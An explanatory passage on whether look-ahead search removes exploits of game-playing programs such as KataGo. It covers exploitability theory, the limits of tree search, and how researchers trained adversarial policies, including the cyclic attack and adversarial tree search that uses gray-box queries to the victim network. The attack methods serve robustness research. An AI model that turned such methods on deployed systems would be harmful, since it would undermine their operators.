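# Whether test-time search removes exploits of learned game-playing policies

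## What it means for search to remove an exploit

The strongest Go and chess programs combine a neural network, trained on a very large number of games, with a search that looks ahead during play. The network quickly judges moves and positions, and the search tests those judgments by working through possible continuations. Such programs play far above the level of the best humans, yet some lose repeatedly to an opponent that has found one particular weakness. A repeatable way of beating such a program is an exploit. Even a large amount of search can fail to remove an exploit, although search examines the exact position on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, still lost most of its games to one exploit, the cyclic attack, while searching ten million positions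 per move.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. Sometimes two neighbouring groups of opposite colours are both short of liberties and only one can survive. In simple cases the players can tell which by counting liberties. A group with five beats a group with four, whoever moves first. The cyclic attack depends on a race of this kind, which an amateur can usually judge correctly.

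A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in the matches that Wang and colleagues ran). Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs usually play under rules that score the board automatically, with little or no removal of dead stones, so a program that passes too early can lose a game that two human players would agree it had won.

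Handicap stones are free moves that the weaker player gets before the game starts. Four stones give a serious advantage between players of similar strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

### What the network proposes and what search changes

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had two networks. Its policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability of being played. That probability, before any search, is the move's prior. Its value network estimated the expected result from a position as a single number. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the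 time, and the value network on 30 million positions from games the program played against itself. For KataGo, which has a single network with two outputs, "policy network" and "value network" mean the parts that do these jobs.

The most famous move of the Lee match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's priors came from a network trained to imitate humans, so the prior for move 37 was presumably about that small, and the policy network playing without search would almost never have chosen it.

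AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations over many passes. Each pass, or visit, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum of two quantities: the average result of earlier visits to that move, and a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the move gets more visits. When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate of that position with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. The combined value goes into the averages of all the moves along the path. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most visits.

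A move with a tiny prior gets few visits at first. If those visits give good results, its average value rises and the search visits it more often. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that Move 37 must have had a very high searched value to outweigh its low prior. This correction depends on the value network, though, because a search that ends in positions the network misjudges will average wrong values.

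Search greatly improves ordinary play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about 75% of games, so the network alone would hardly ever beat the full program. But these ratings summarize results against a pool of other players, none of which had trained specifically to beat AlphaGo Zero. They don't measure worst-case performance, which requires some game theory to analyze.

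### Value, best response and exploitability

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games: what one player wins, the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly at random. Write $v(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. The minimax theorem says that

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} v(\pi,\sigma).$$

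The number $v^*$ is the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees at least $v^*$ against every opponent is an equilibrium strategy. The best response to a fixed strategy $\pi$ is the opponent's strategy that holds $\pi$ to its lowest payoff, and the exploitability of $\pi$ is the distance between that payoff and the value:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma).$$

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, and every other strategy has positive exploitability. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average it over the two seats because the first and second players have different expected payoffs in many games.

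Rock-paper-scissors is a small example of this. A win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. To find the best response, we only need to check the three opponents who always play the same option, because a mixture of them can only score an average of their results.

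| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 (against scissors) | 1/4 (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 (against rock) | 1/4 (against scissors) | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/4 (against paper) | 1/2 (against rock) | −0.25 |

Constant paper is the best response, and the rock-heavy player loses 0.25 per game to it, so the exploitability is 0.25.

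The rock-heavy player, however, breaks even against an equilibrium player, so a long match against a perfect opponent would never expose the bias. Exposing it takes an opponent who favors paper, but always playing paper is a poor strategy in general because it loses every game to constant scissors. Adversaries in Go are also weak in general. The program that Wang and colleagues used to beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo themselves.

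### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

Calculating the best response in rock-paper-scissors took three short sums. In a game with a tree of moves, the calculation has to go through the entire tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. The no-limit version has around 10<sup>160</sup> and Go about 10<sup>170</sup>, so nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program.

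Researchers can freeze the program under attack, the victim, and train another program, the adversary, to beat it. With the victim frozen, learning to win is an ordinary one-player problem. The true best response does at least as well against the victim as the trained strategy $\sigma'$, so $v^* - v(\pi,\sigma')$ is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss 0. The half point in White's bonus rules out ties, so under perfect play the same colour always wins, and the value is 0.5 for two players who take each colour equally often. If an adversary wins 90% of such games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

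The bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues attacked some deliberately bad poker strategies whose exact weakness they knew. Summed over both seats, their adversary won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game against a player who bets at random, but only 1.61 of 2.33 against one who always calls. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.) In chess, their adversary beat an early version of a trained program but made no progress against later versions. They did not take this as proof that the later versions were sound, because they suspected that the adversary never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

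In chess and Go, if a program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one winning line can keep winning with it. By the formula, a very strong chess program with one such weakness is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed asking how hard an exploit is to find, for instance how much training an adversary needs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this difficulty for Go as the least computation needed to produce an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate.

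### Hidden cards and pieces

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and each position has a definite result under perfect play no matter how the players reached it. A search can therefore start from the current position and ignore earlier moves. Silver and colleagues noted in 2016 that Monte Carlo tree search converges to optimal play as the number of visits grows without limit. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and games last about 150 moves, so that limit is far out of reach, but more search at least moves towards it.

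In poker and Stratego, players cannot see each other's cards or the identity of each other's pieces. The right decision depends on how likely each hidden possibility is, which depends on how the opponent has been playing. Search that assumes a fixed opponent strategy can therefore introduce a weakness that the original policy did not have. Suppose rock-paper-scissors is played with cards, and one player lays a card face down before the other answers. If the second player chooses uniformly at random, no opponent can exploit them. If they instead run a search that assumes the first player chooses each option a third of the time, every answer has an average payoff of zero, so the search may choose rock every time. An opponent who notices this can play paper and win every game.

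Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* that reasoning during play from any fixed belief about the opponent's past decisions can produce highly exploitable strategies. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that the tree search that works well in Go cannot minimise exploitability in poker. Poker programs instead use subgame solving, which computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand and, in its safer forms, lets the opponent's earlier play vary.

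### Two questions to keep apart

A network with one visit per move and the same network with a thousand visits are different strategies. Let $\pi_k$ be the agent with $k$ visits. The question "Does search remove the exploit?" can then mean two things.

One test of whether search removes an exploit is whether more search defeats a known attack. The experimenter keeps a single adversary fixed, raises the victim's number of search visits $k$, and records how often the victim wins. Tseng and colleagues define the victim's inference-compute robustness as the rate at which its wins increase with $k$. For comparison, they also play the victim against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra visits help much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim lacks this kind of robustness.

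The other question is whether more search removes every exploit that a newly trained adversary could find. The attacker trains again, against $\pi_k$ itself, and the relevant measure is the exploitability of $\pi_k$, which takes a minimum over every possible opponent.

A correction can stop a known exploit without making the player less exploitable. If a correction moved the rock-heavy player to a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, the old exploit, constant paper, would lose 0.25 per game. Anyone who tested only constant paper would conclude that the player was fixed. But constant rock would win 0.25 per game against the new mixture, so the player would be as exploitable as before.

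Something similar happened in Go when KataGo's developers retrained the network instead of adding search. They trained it on positions from the cyclic attack, and the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variant of the old strategy.

A single newly trained adversary that wins reliably is also enough to show that the victim is exploitable. If the adversary fails, the victim may be sound, or the adversary may have stopped training too soon. Insufficient training is harder to rule out when the victim searches more, because each training game then takes more compute.

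## How tree search corrects a network's errors, and how long that can take

Extra visits help against an exploit only if enough of them go to the line of play the network has misjudged. A simple rule decides where each visit goes, and we can use it to estimate how long a search will overlook a given move.

### One visit, step by step

At each position on the way down the tree, a visit takes the move $a$ with the highest score

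$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the move's prior, $n(a)$ is the number of earlier visits to the move, and $N$ is the total number of visits over all moves in the position. $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after $a$. The second term is the bonus, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that scores best for the opponent. The opponent's priors come from the same network, so the search in effect models an opponent who plays like the program itself.

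When the walk leaves the tree, the search adds the new position, and the network produces a value for it and a prior for every legal move there. KataGo uses the network's value alone, or the actual result if the game is over, without AlphaGo's quick playouts. The search includes that value in the average $Q$ of every move on the path and increases each move's count by one. In a thousand visits, the search evaluates about a thousand positions.

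The bonus lets search correct a bad prior. While a move gets no visits, $n(a)$ stays fixed and $N$ grows, so the move's bonus rises in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, while the bonus of the move that gets nearly all the visits shrinks towards zero. Eventually the neglected move has the highest score and gets a visit.

### The wait for a neglected move

Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and $c = 1$. The network gives a losing move a prior close to 1, and that move has an average value of 0.95. One other move would save the game, but its prior $P$ is tiny. The search has never tried this move, so the program gives it a provisional value of 0.75 in place of an average.

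After $N$ visits the saving move scores $0.75 + P\sqrt{N}$, and the favoured move scores about $0.95 + 1/\sqrt{N}$. The search therefore first tries the saving move when

$$P\sqrt{N} > 0.20 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With a prior of 0.01 this takes about 600 visits. With a prior of 0.0001 it takes about 4 million.

| Prior of the saving move | Visits before the first try, provisional value 0.75 | Visits before the first try, provisional value 0.95 |
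|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | about 600 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | about 42,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 4 million | about 10,000 |

For very small priors, the wait in the middle column is roughly $(0.20/P)^2$, so a prior 100 times smaller means a wait 10,000 times longer. Much of this wait comes from the provisional value. If the saving move started level with the favoured one, the wait would be only about $1/P$, as the right-hand column shows.

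But one try is rarely enough to change the program's choice. If the value network gives the positions after both moves the same value, 0.95, the visits settle in proportion to the priors, and a saving move with a prior of 0.01 keeps getting about 1% of them however long the search runs. KataGo's creator, Wu (2019), points out this property of the formula in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. If the network instead gives the saving move 0.97, that move becomes the most visited after roughly 10,000 visits with a prior of 0.01. With a prior of 0.0001 it takes about 8 million, because the favoured move has already collected 4 million visits before the saving move gets its first.

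This example simplifies a real search. It keeps the values fixed, but in practice the favoured move's average may fall as the search looks deeper, and then the switch comes sooner. It also leaves out all the other moves and puts the saving move at the start of the tree. If the saving move comes later, $N$ counts only the visits that reach that later position. If that position gets one visit in 50, the search would need about 30,000 visits at the start of the tree, compared with 600 in the example.

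In KataGo's version of the rule, $c$ is 1.1 and the provisional value of an untried move is the value of the current position minus $0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}}$, where $P_{\text{explored}}$ is the total prior of the moves already tried. In the example that total is close to 1, which gives the 0.75. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program from a volunteer training project, has a similar reduction, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi purely by playing against itself, does not.

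During training, KataGo adds random noise to the priors at the start of the tree, making them 75% network output and 25% noise. If a fifth of the noise lands on the saving move, its prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.05. KataGo also drops the 0.2 reduction at the start of the tree and guarantees each tried move a minimum number of visits, because Wu had noticed that good moves found through noise were often evaluated badly at first and then not visited again. The network learns from the resulting visit counts, so its prior for the move goes up. But this helps only in the kinds of positions that KataGo reaches when playing itself, and KataGo switches the noise off when it searches at full strength. Later versions also send more visits to moves whose results vary widely.

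### When the value network is wrong everywhere

A search can visit the right move many times and still reject it if the network misjudges the positions at the ends of the lines that follow. If the errors in the network's evaluations are random and independent, averaging 10,000 evaluations cuts the typical error by a factor of 100. But if the network makes the same mistake in every position that contains a certain pattern, averaging over those positions doesn't reduce the mistake, however many of them the search visits.

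In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested this on Go endgames, where a solver can calculate perfect play. They used 22 published problems in which most of the board is settled and White moves first and can win by half a point. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. For a much weaker network, 100 visits raised the success rate only from 40% to 44%.

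They then doubled the number of search visits ten times, up to 102,400. The weak network's success rate rose steadily but got no higher than about 60%. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then started to fall.

In one problem, only one move wins, and KataGo never settled on it, even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of the search went to a losing move, even though that move had started with a low prior. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, although the position was won. In a version of another problem, KataGo began picking a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search went deeper. It rated the losing moves as highly as the winning ones, so the search had no basis for choosing between them.

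These errors are tiny and occur in constructed puzzles. Husna and Müller attribute them to long corridors of points with nearly equal value, where the network has not learned which point is worth slightly more. In matches against the solver from a larger and easier set of endgames, KataGo with 500 visits kept its win 90.8% of the time. Nobody trained an opponent to lead KataGo into such positions, so the study doesn't measure how exploitable they make it. It does show that more search can make a move choice worse, which the table of waiting times doesn't show. Search can also be inconclusive. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), attempts to analyse a notoriously difficult problem from *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous collection of Go problems, with programs like AlphaZero had not given a definitive answer.

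### Ladders

Years before the cyclic attack, Go programs were known to misplay ladders, which beginners learn to handle in their first weeks. In a ladder, one player chases a group that has a single liberty left. The defender has only one move that escapes immediate capture, and the attacker has only one move that renews the threat. The same situation then recurs one step further along the diagonal, and the chase can cross the whole board. If it runs into the edge or the attacker's stones, the defender loses the group. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker is usually left badly overextended. A ladder can decide the game, and its result depends on stones that may be 15 lines away.

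People read ladders easily because there's nothing to choose, so they follow the diagonal across the board and look at what is there. A tree search has to build the same sequence one position at a time. Facebook AI (2019), announcing a new version of its Go program ELF OpenGo, explained that even if each correct move is likely, the chance of picking all of them in a long sequence is low. Suppose the search sends 90% of its visits to the right move at each step. After 30 moves, $0.9^{30}$ or about 4% of the visits are still on the ladder. If the share is 80%, about 12 visits in 10,000 are left. The other visits end somewhere off the ladder or partway along it, where the value network has to estimate how the ladder will end.

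An early version of ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It searched about 80,000 visits per move, while the humans had unlimited time. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested the program on 100 ladder scenarios throughout a later training run. Its handling of ladders fluctuated a lot, improving while the learning rate (the size of each training update) stayed the same, getting worse whenever they lowered the rate, and then recovering. The program still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally reduced them but did not eliminate them.

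Search improved ordinary playing strength much more. In games between two copies of the final network, the side with twice as many visits won 80 to 90% of its games as White and 55 to 75% as Black, though Black's gain shrank towards zero at the highest visit counts. ELF OpenGo is therefore an early example of a program that gets much stronger with search but keeps a specific blind spot.

Tian and colleagues suspected that the network's design made ladders hard to learn. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and they thought such a network lacks the right built-in assumptions for ladders and so memorises particular cases instead. Facebook AI also thought that each extra length of ladder probably took extra training.

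ELF OpenGo's weakness with ladders did not make it lose any of its 20 games against professionals. Its estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly in some of them, partly because of ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. Wang and colleagues report that ladders trouble many Go programs, even with thousands of visits per move. They single out the cyclic attack because it wins consistently and still works against a very large amount of search.

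KataGo's developers solved the ladder problem by hand, with separate code that works out which stones a ladder can capture and adds the answer to the network's input. They did something similar for liberties, because programs occasionally failed to notice that the next move would capture a very large group. Wang and colleagues note that this approach requires someone to know about the flaw first. Nobody knew that the cyclic weakness could be exploited consistently until the team trained its adversary.

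Long sequences are also hard when one side has many options but a simple plan. Wang and colleagues drew a position in which Black has several disconnected groups. Black wins by connecting any two groups that White plays between, or any two groups at all if White plays elsewhere, but loses if it fails to do this even once. When KataGo played both sides of this position, Black lost 40% of the time.

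### Averages that change slowly

The search may find the refutation of its favourite move and still play that move. Suppose a move has had 1,000 visits with an average value of 0.95, and the search then discovers a reply that wins for the opponent. From now on, every visit to the move returns −1. After $m$ such visits the average is

$$\frac{950 - m}{1000 + m},$$

which falls to 0.75 after about 114 visits and to zero after 950. With a million visits on the move instead of a thousand, those numbers become 114,000 and 950,000. A late discovery costs more to act on, in proportion to the visits the move has already collected.

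In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) measured how many visits a search needs to settle on the right first move in artificial game trees 20 moves deep. One of the two first moves wins for the searching player, but most of the positions after it look worse on average than those after the other move, which loses. When the winning plan needed two correct moves near the start and the opponent's refutation of the losing move was deep, the search took about 560 visits if its first few samples happened to favor the right move, and about 3,800 if they didn't. When both plans were deep, it took 30,000 and 33,000 visits. The first samples mattered little in that case because the search spent a long time in the losing branch either way.

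Averaging protects the search against a single large error by the value network, but it also makes the search slow to react when a single line really does refute a move. The search could instead give each position the value of its best move, as the alpha-beta search in most chess programs does. Ramanujan and colleagues found that natural alternatives of this kind tend to be very brittle. With a value network, one position that the network overrates by a wide margin could decide the whole search.

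### Convergence in the limit

In the long run, none of these obstacles can stop the search. The guarantee goes back to an older version of Monte Carlo tree search called UCT, which has no network and no priors. It picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}.$$

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the estimates of the tree search algorithm UCT converge to the correct values as the number of visits grows, and they bounded the error after a finite number of visits. Their proof covers one-player decision problems. Ramanujan and colleagues state that in two-player games the estimates converge to the result under perfect play by both sides.

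The argument works backwards from the end of the game. The bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, so the search keeps returning to every move. One move before the end, the results are exact, so the search can eventually tell good moves from bad ones, and the share of its visits that goes to bad moves shrinks towards zero. The average in that position then approaches the value of its best move. This gives the positions one move earlier reliable averages, and the same reasoning applies move by move back to the start.

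The rule in modern Go programs behaves the same way as long as every legal move has a prior above zero. If a move is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, the search visits it in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, a shrinking share of the total. The network's errors also eventually stop affecting the search, because in a finite game the tree must at some point reach the end of every line, where the rules determine the result.

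So unlimited search would remove every exploit of a Go program. The proof gives little indication of how many visits are enough, because it works backward through the tree, and each level must converge before the level above it can.

### The worst case

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which tree search takes extremely long to find the best move. A player in a corridor with $D$ steps can leave or walk on at each step. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, leaving at the second gives $1 - 2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Only walking all the way to the end gives 1. With 20 steps, the exits give 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so each later exit the search samples makes walking on look worse.

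Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proof and extended it to the selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits that have passed the point $d$ steps along the corridor just before the search first reaches the end. For the search to get to the end, walking on must score at least as well as leaving at every single step. But leaving at step $d$ pays $1 - d/D$, and everything the search has seen beyond it pays $1 - (d+1)/D$ at best. The bonus for walking on has to make up the difference, which is at least $1/D$:

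$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d + 1} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2.$$

(Both moves have a prior of one half, and $c$ here already includes it.)

Each step back towards the start therefore squares the number of visits, up to a constant factor. When $c = 2$ and $D = 20$, $cD = 40$. If some point in the corridor needs a million visits, the point before it needs at least 625 million, the one before that about $2 \times 10^{14}$, and the one before that about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Orseau and Munos calculate that the search needs more than $10^{200}$ visits to find the end of this 20-step corridor. Checking every line of the tree would take about a million. UCT is worse still, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so each step back exponentiates the number of visits instead of squaring it.

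Coquelin and Munos explain that the bonus is meant to cover the uncertainty in $Q$ but is too small to do so. Its formula assumes that the results are independent samples from a fixed distribution, but in a tree the results behind a move depend on how well the search has learned to play there. They also describe a safer rule whose bonus grows exponentially with the number of moves still to come. It has a far better worst case, but it divides its visits almost evenly between the two moves for a very long time, even if every line behind one of them wins and every line behind the other loses. Go programs can look far ahead only because they ignore most moves, which they couldn't do under the safer rule.

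The result shows that the search does terribly on some tree, but not that any real Go position resembles that tree. The proof assumes equal priors and no value network, and a search whose trained network put 99% of its prior on continuing down the corridor would reach the end quickly. Orseau and Munos also note that a program could escape the bound by never visiting a finished game twice, although the problem returns if the tree never ends. Ramanujan and colleagues object that such bounds don't explain why UCT did so well in Go with the limited number of visits available in real games.

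They therefore studied easier trees, in which the winning plan depends on two correct moves. The time to find the plan still grew exponentially with the depth of those moves, but at a much lower rate. By their fitted formula, putting the second move 10 turns deeper makes the search take about 75 times as long. They attribute this growth to the opponent, who keeps switching to other replies when losing, so the search has to find the winning answer to each. In a single-player game, the search can stick to a good line once it finds one.

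In ordinary games, positions that defeat the search turn up only by chance, so a program that handles nearly all positions well will seldom meet one. But an adversary trained against that program is rewarded for reaching them. It still has to find such positions, and it can use only those that the victim allows. Researchers have to measure how close these positions come to the worst case.

### Shallow traps

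The search can also miss a danger only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied shallow traps, positions in which one wrong move gives the opponent a short forced win. They found these surprisingly often in chess, even in games between grandmasters. A search that checks every reply finds such a trap once it searches deep enough, but UCT failed to identify the traps and spent much of its time on lines far deeper than necessary.

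A 2012 paper by the same researchers extends the idea to soft traps, where the wrong move loses a significant advantage but not necessarily the game. It compares exhaustive searches that look two and eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. In 26 of 50 complete grandmaster games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move at least once. In one position, the shallow search moved Black's king into the corner, which let White advance a pawn and trap a rook. The deeper search found the pawn move that prevents this.

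UCT still played chess poorly when Ramanujan and colleagues replaced its random playouts with the evaluation function of a standard chess program. Even with 50,000 visits, this version was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep that used the same evaluation. They concluded that chess differs from Go in the shape of its game tree, and that the lack of a good evaluation was not the main reason UCT did badly at chess.

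These experiments predate AlphaZero, which later reached a superhuman level at chess with Monte Carlo tree search and a trained network. The network's priors can direct the search to the move that springs a trap, provided that similar traps came up in training. The 2010 paper's finding that shallow traps are unlikely in Go describes games in which neither player is trying to create one. In the cyclic attack, the attacker deliberately builds a trap from a shape that rarely occurs in normal play.

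## How an adversary is trained against an agent that searches

Wang and colleagues let their adversary consult the victim's network during play. The adversary therefore knows how the victim will reply, which makes it much easier to set a trap on purpose.

### What the attacker may do

The adversary can only place stones or pass. The victim is frozen, so it cannot learn from its losses. The adversary may feed any position into the victim's network and read the priors and the value, but may not see the network's weights or use them to compute gradients. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. It describes an attacker who can run a copy of the program, as anyone can with KataGo.

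An attacker could in principle beat KataGo by training a better Go program, or by searching much more than KataGo does. Neither would show that KataGo has a particular weakness. The team therefore reports how much compute each adversary took to train and how often it wins. They also check that the adversary loses to amateurs, which a generally stronger program would not.

### Learning from games against the victim

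KataGo trains on games against itself, but the adversary trains on games against the frozen victim, a procedure Wang and colleagues call victim-play. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim. Otherwise its training resembles KataGo's.

The adversary's network starts with random weights because copying KataGo's weights would require reading them. A random start also makes the adversary more likely to find weaknesses than to become a slightly stronger KataGo. The network is small, so one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's strongest network needed.

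A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, and it is hard to learn how to win from losses alone. KataGo's training method helps because the network learns to predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point at the end, and it can learn this from lost games too. The adversary also followed a curriculum, in which it first played a weak victim and moved on to a stronger one once it won often enough.

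The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. In the first 11, the adversary played against saved copies of KataGo's network from successive points in its training, all without search. The remaining stages kept the strongest network and raised its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win half its games to advance from the early stages and three quarters to advance from the later ones.

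The attack changed during training. A Go expert on the team reviewed sampled games and found no consistent pattern in the early wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring its victims into building one huge group with few liberties. This beat KataGo without search but almost never beat it with 4,096 visits, since the victim could usually still save the group until just before the capture. The cyclic attack replaced this strategy at around 270 million steps, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. According to the expert, early versions of the cyclic attack captured the group too soon after the victim's decisive mistake, so a modest search could detect the capture in advance. Later versions left a longer gap. Training against victims that searched seems to have favoured an exploit that search has trouble detecting.

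An exploit learned only against a victim that doesn't search can fail when the victim does search. The team's first adversary, trained without the search stages, beat searchless KataGo in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, but it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits per move. The team also blocked the trick with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing cannot change the result. They then repeated the attack against this patched KataGo, which produced the cyclic adversary.

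Tseng and colleagues continued training earlier adversaries rather than starting from a random one. In some experiments they deliberately chose an adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that it could find a different one.

### Searching with a model of the victim

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will find good replies, which is the wrong assumption for setting traps. Suppose the adversary can play a move that wins if the victim overlooks one particular reply and loses otherwise. On the scale from −1 to 1, a search that finds the reply will give the move a value close to −1. But if the victim plays that reply only 5% of the time, the move is actually worth

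$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90.$$

Wang and colleagues changed the search to account for this and called the result adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). On the adversary's turns, A-MCTS chooses moves by the usual formula. On the victim's turns, it predicts what the victim will do, and its three versions differ in how they predict this.

A-MCTS-S, the variant that needs the least compute, draws the victim's move at random according to the priors from the victim's policy network. The averages in the tree include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, presumably because the adversary's network has trained only on its own turns. A-MCTS-S models a victim that plays without search almost exactly, but it underestimates one that searches.

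When the victim doesn't search, the remaining inaccuracy in simulating it comes from symmetry. A Go position has eight equivalent rotations and reflections, but a network may give slightly different priors for each. KataGo averages over several of these versions when it chooses its actual move. A-MCTS-S++ copies this averaging, which can multiply the computation needed to simulate the victim by up to eight. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S.

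A-MCTS-R runs the victim's whole search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree. If the simulated search has the same settings as the real victim, it models the victim perfectly apart from the randomness in the search. The adversary normally uses 600 visits per move, so each move against a victim with $k$ visits takes roughly $600k$ victim evaluations, or about 2.5 million when $k$ is 4,096. When $k$ is ten million, the victim needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so simulating it 600 times would take at least 25 days.

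The team also proposed training a separate network to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. Running this method would take about as much compute as A-MCTS-S, but they did not test it. Starting the network from the victim's weights would break the gray-box rule, and training it from random weights would probably take a very large number of games.

### How much a wrong model costs

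Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary that tricks it into passing won 15% of games when it modelled the victim without search and 88% when it simulated the victim's search. At 16 victim visits, it won only 8% even with the full simulation. The low win rate at 8 visits was therefore mostly due to modelling the victim without search, but by 16 visits the search itself was defeating the trick.

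An older version of the cyclic adversary, trained against a victim using at most 256 visits, won all its test games with A-MCTS-R but fewer with A-MCTS-S++. The final version could not gain as much from A-MCTS-R, because it already won nearly every game with A-MCTS-S at up to 128 victim visits, the highest level at which running A-MCTS-R was practical.

Some of the adversary's losses show how modeling the victim without search hurts its play. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the cyclic group immediately or on its next move, but played elsewhere and let it escape. In some of these games, the searchless model predicted that the victim would not defend, so delaying the capture seemed safe, but the real victim, with search, was about to defend.

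The adversary may not need to simulate the victim's search in full. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, and in five of those losses it had held a winning position. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and ran A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated victim search.

| Simulated victim visits | Positions saved, out of 5 | Extra visits per adversary move |
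|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 | none |
| 10 | 2 | about 6,000 |
| 100 | 3 | about 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | about 6 million |
| 100,000 | 5 | about 60 million |

Simulating 100 visits saved three positions and took about 6% as much computation as the victim spends on its own move. If the adversary had then won all three games, it would have won 44 of 50 instead of 41.

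The team tested only five positions, all chosen because the search that uses less compute had failed there, so the test could not show whether A-MCTS-R sometimes spoils positions that the other search wins. Full games were a fairer test. A weaker version of the adversary, with 128 visits per move, played 48 games at each level of simulation against KataGo with 8,192 visits. Its win rate tended to rise with more simulated visits, although not at every step.

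### The attack on AlphaZero

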